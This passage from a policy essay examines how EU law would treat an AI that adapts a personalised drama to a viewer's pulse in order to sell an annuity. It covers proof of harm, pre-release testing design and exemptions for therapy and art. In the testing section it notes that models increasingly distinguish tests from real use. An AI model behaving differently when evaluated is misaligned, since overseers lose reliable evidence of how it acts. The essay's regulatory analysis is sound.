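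Harm would be harder to prove. Suppose 10,000 people watch the drama and 300 buy the annuity. Another 10,000, assigned at random, watch a version in which the harbourmaster never mentions annuities, and 200 buy it. The drama seems to have caused about 100 extra sales, but nobody can tell which buyers it swayed. There is about a two in three chance that any one buyer would have bought the annuity anyway. A court that considered the man's case alone, and asked whether the drama more likely than not caused his purchase, would have to find for the firm.

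Article 5 also counts harm to groups, which makes proof easier. If each of the 100 extra buyers lost €6,000, the total would be €600,000. But that figure assumes that they would otherwise have bought the rival annuity. Some might have left the money in a savings account, and might be better off with even a poor annuity. The article sets no sum at which a loss becomes significant, and only the firm or its platform can run the comparison. Proof would be harder if the drama promoted a candidate for mayor, because the harm from a changed vote can't be measured in money.

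Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but it does not list grief or loneliness. It requires no manipulative technique, so it could protect children from an open sales pitch, though it has a similar harm requirement.

Older rules may fit the annuity drama better. EU consumer law treats hiding the commercial purpose of a sales message as a misleading omission if it is likely to affect a consumer's decision, even without significant harm. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that a separate directive on audiovisual media bans subliminal techniques in commercial communications. That directive may not cover a drama generated for one viewer, however. Outside Europe, Washington State's My Health My Data Act (2023) includes vital signs in its definition of health data. Companies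 generally need consent to collect such data beyond what a requested service requires, and this would include collecting a viewer's pulse to sell him an annuity.

### Testing before release

Before selling the product, a developer could check whether it weakens judgment by running the discrimination test with a strong and a weak case for the same annuity. It would randomly assign each viewer to one version, shown either in the adaptive headset drama or as a fixed film on a flat screen. Afterwards, viewers would rate the annuity, say who they thought had paid for the drama, and divide a small sum of real money between a good savings product and a bad one. The developer would repeat the questions a month later.

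The developer should decide beforehand what result would block the release. Suppose it will not accept a fall in discrimination of more than 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. With 3,100 people in four equal groups and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% margin of error is about 0.21. A measured fall of 0.05 would pass, because the true fall is unlikely to be larger than 0.26. With 280 people, the margin would be 0.70, so the true fall could plausibly be as large as 0.75. If 30% of viewers are likely to skip the follow-up, the developer should recruit about 4,400 to end up with 3,100.

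An outside body should choose the arguments, because a developer could make the weak ones so obviously bad that everybody rejects them even in a headset. If the product failed, one further group could watch the fixed film in a headset and another could watch the adaptive drama on a flat screen, which would show whether the headset or the adaptation caused the failure.

The test is seriously limited because the model writes a new drama for each customer and its later versions may work differently. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. Developers would therefore need to keep examining a sample of real sessions, with viewers' permission, and repeat the experiment after major updates.

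### Therapy, education and art

Strict limits could also block valuable uses of the same technology. A therapist treating a fear of spiders might bring a virtual spider closer as the patient's heart rate falls. A horror game might use the player's pulse to time its scares. Both are live feedback loops that use body data to change how someone feels, and a badly drafted ban would cover them.

Consent and purpose distinguish these cases fairly well. The patient chose the goal, knows about the sensor and can stop, whereas the man in the harbour did not ask to be persuaded to like annuities. A rule could therefore permit adaptation towards a goal the user has chosen and restrict adaptation towards a sponsor's goal. The AI Act already makes some distinctions by purpose. It bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.

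That ban also shows that a strict rule can block useful applications. A headset lesson that slowed down when a pupil's face showed frustration would probably be illegal in a school, even if it taught fractions better. Legislators adopted the ban because pupils can't easily refuse what their school requires, and their consent may mean little.

Consent has limits outside schools too. People accept long terms without reading them, and a viewer asked in the middle of a gripping scene may agree just to get back to the story. Developers should therefore ask for consent before the session, and separately for sensing and sponsorship, because agreeing to one does not imply agreeing to the other.

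Art is harder to accommodate, because some works depend on the audience not knowing what will happen, and many openly try to change people's minds. A playwright who rewrites an ending after watching a preview audience is, in a sense, optimising for persuasion. A ban limited to live adaptation for paying sponsors would not cover her, but it would also not cover a wealthy campaigner who generates his own drama and adapts it to each viewer. Legislators would have to decide whether to treat him as a sponsor or an artist.
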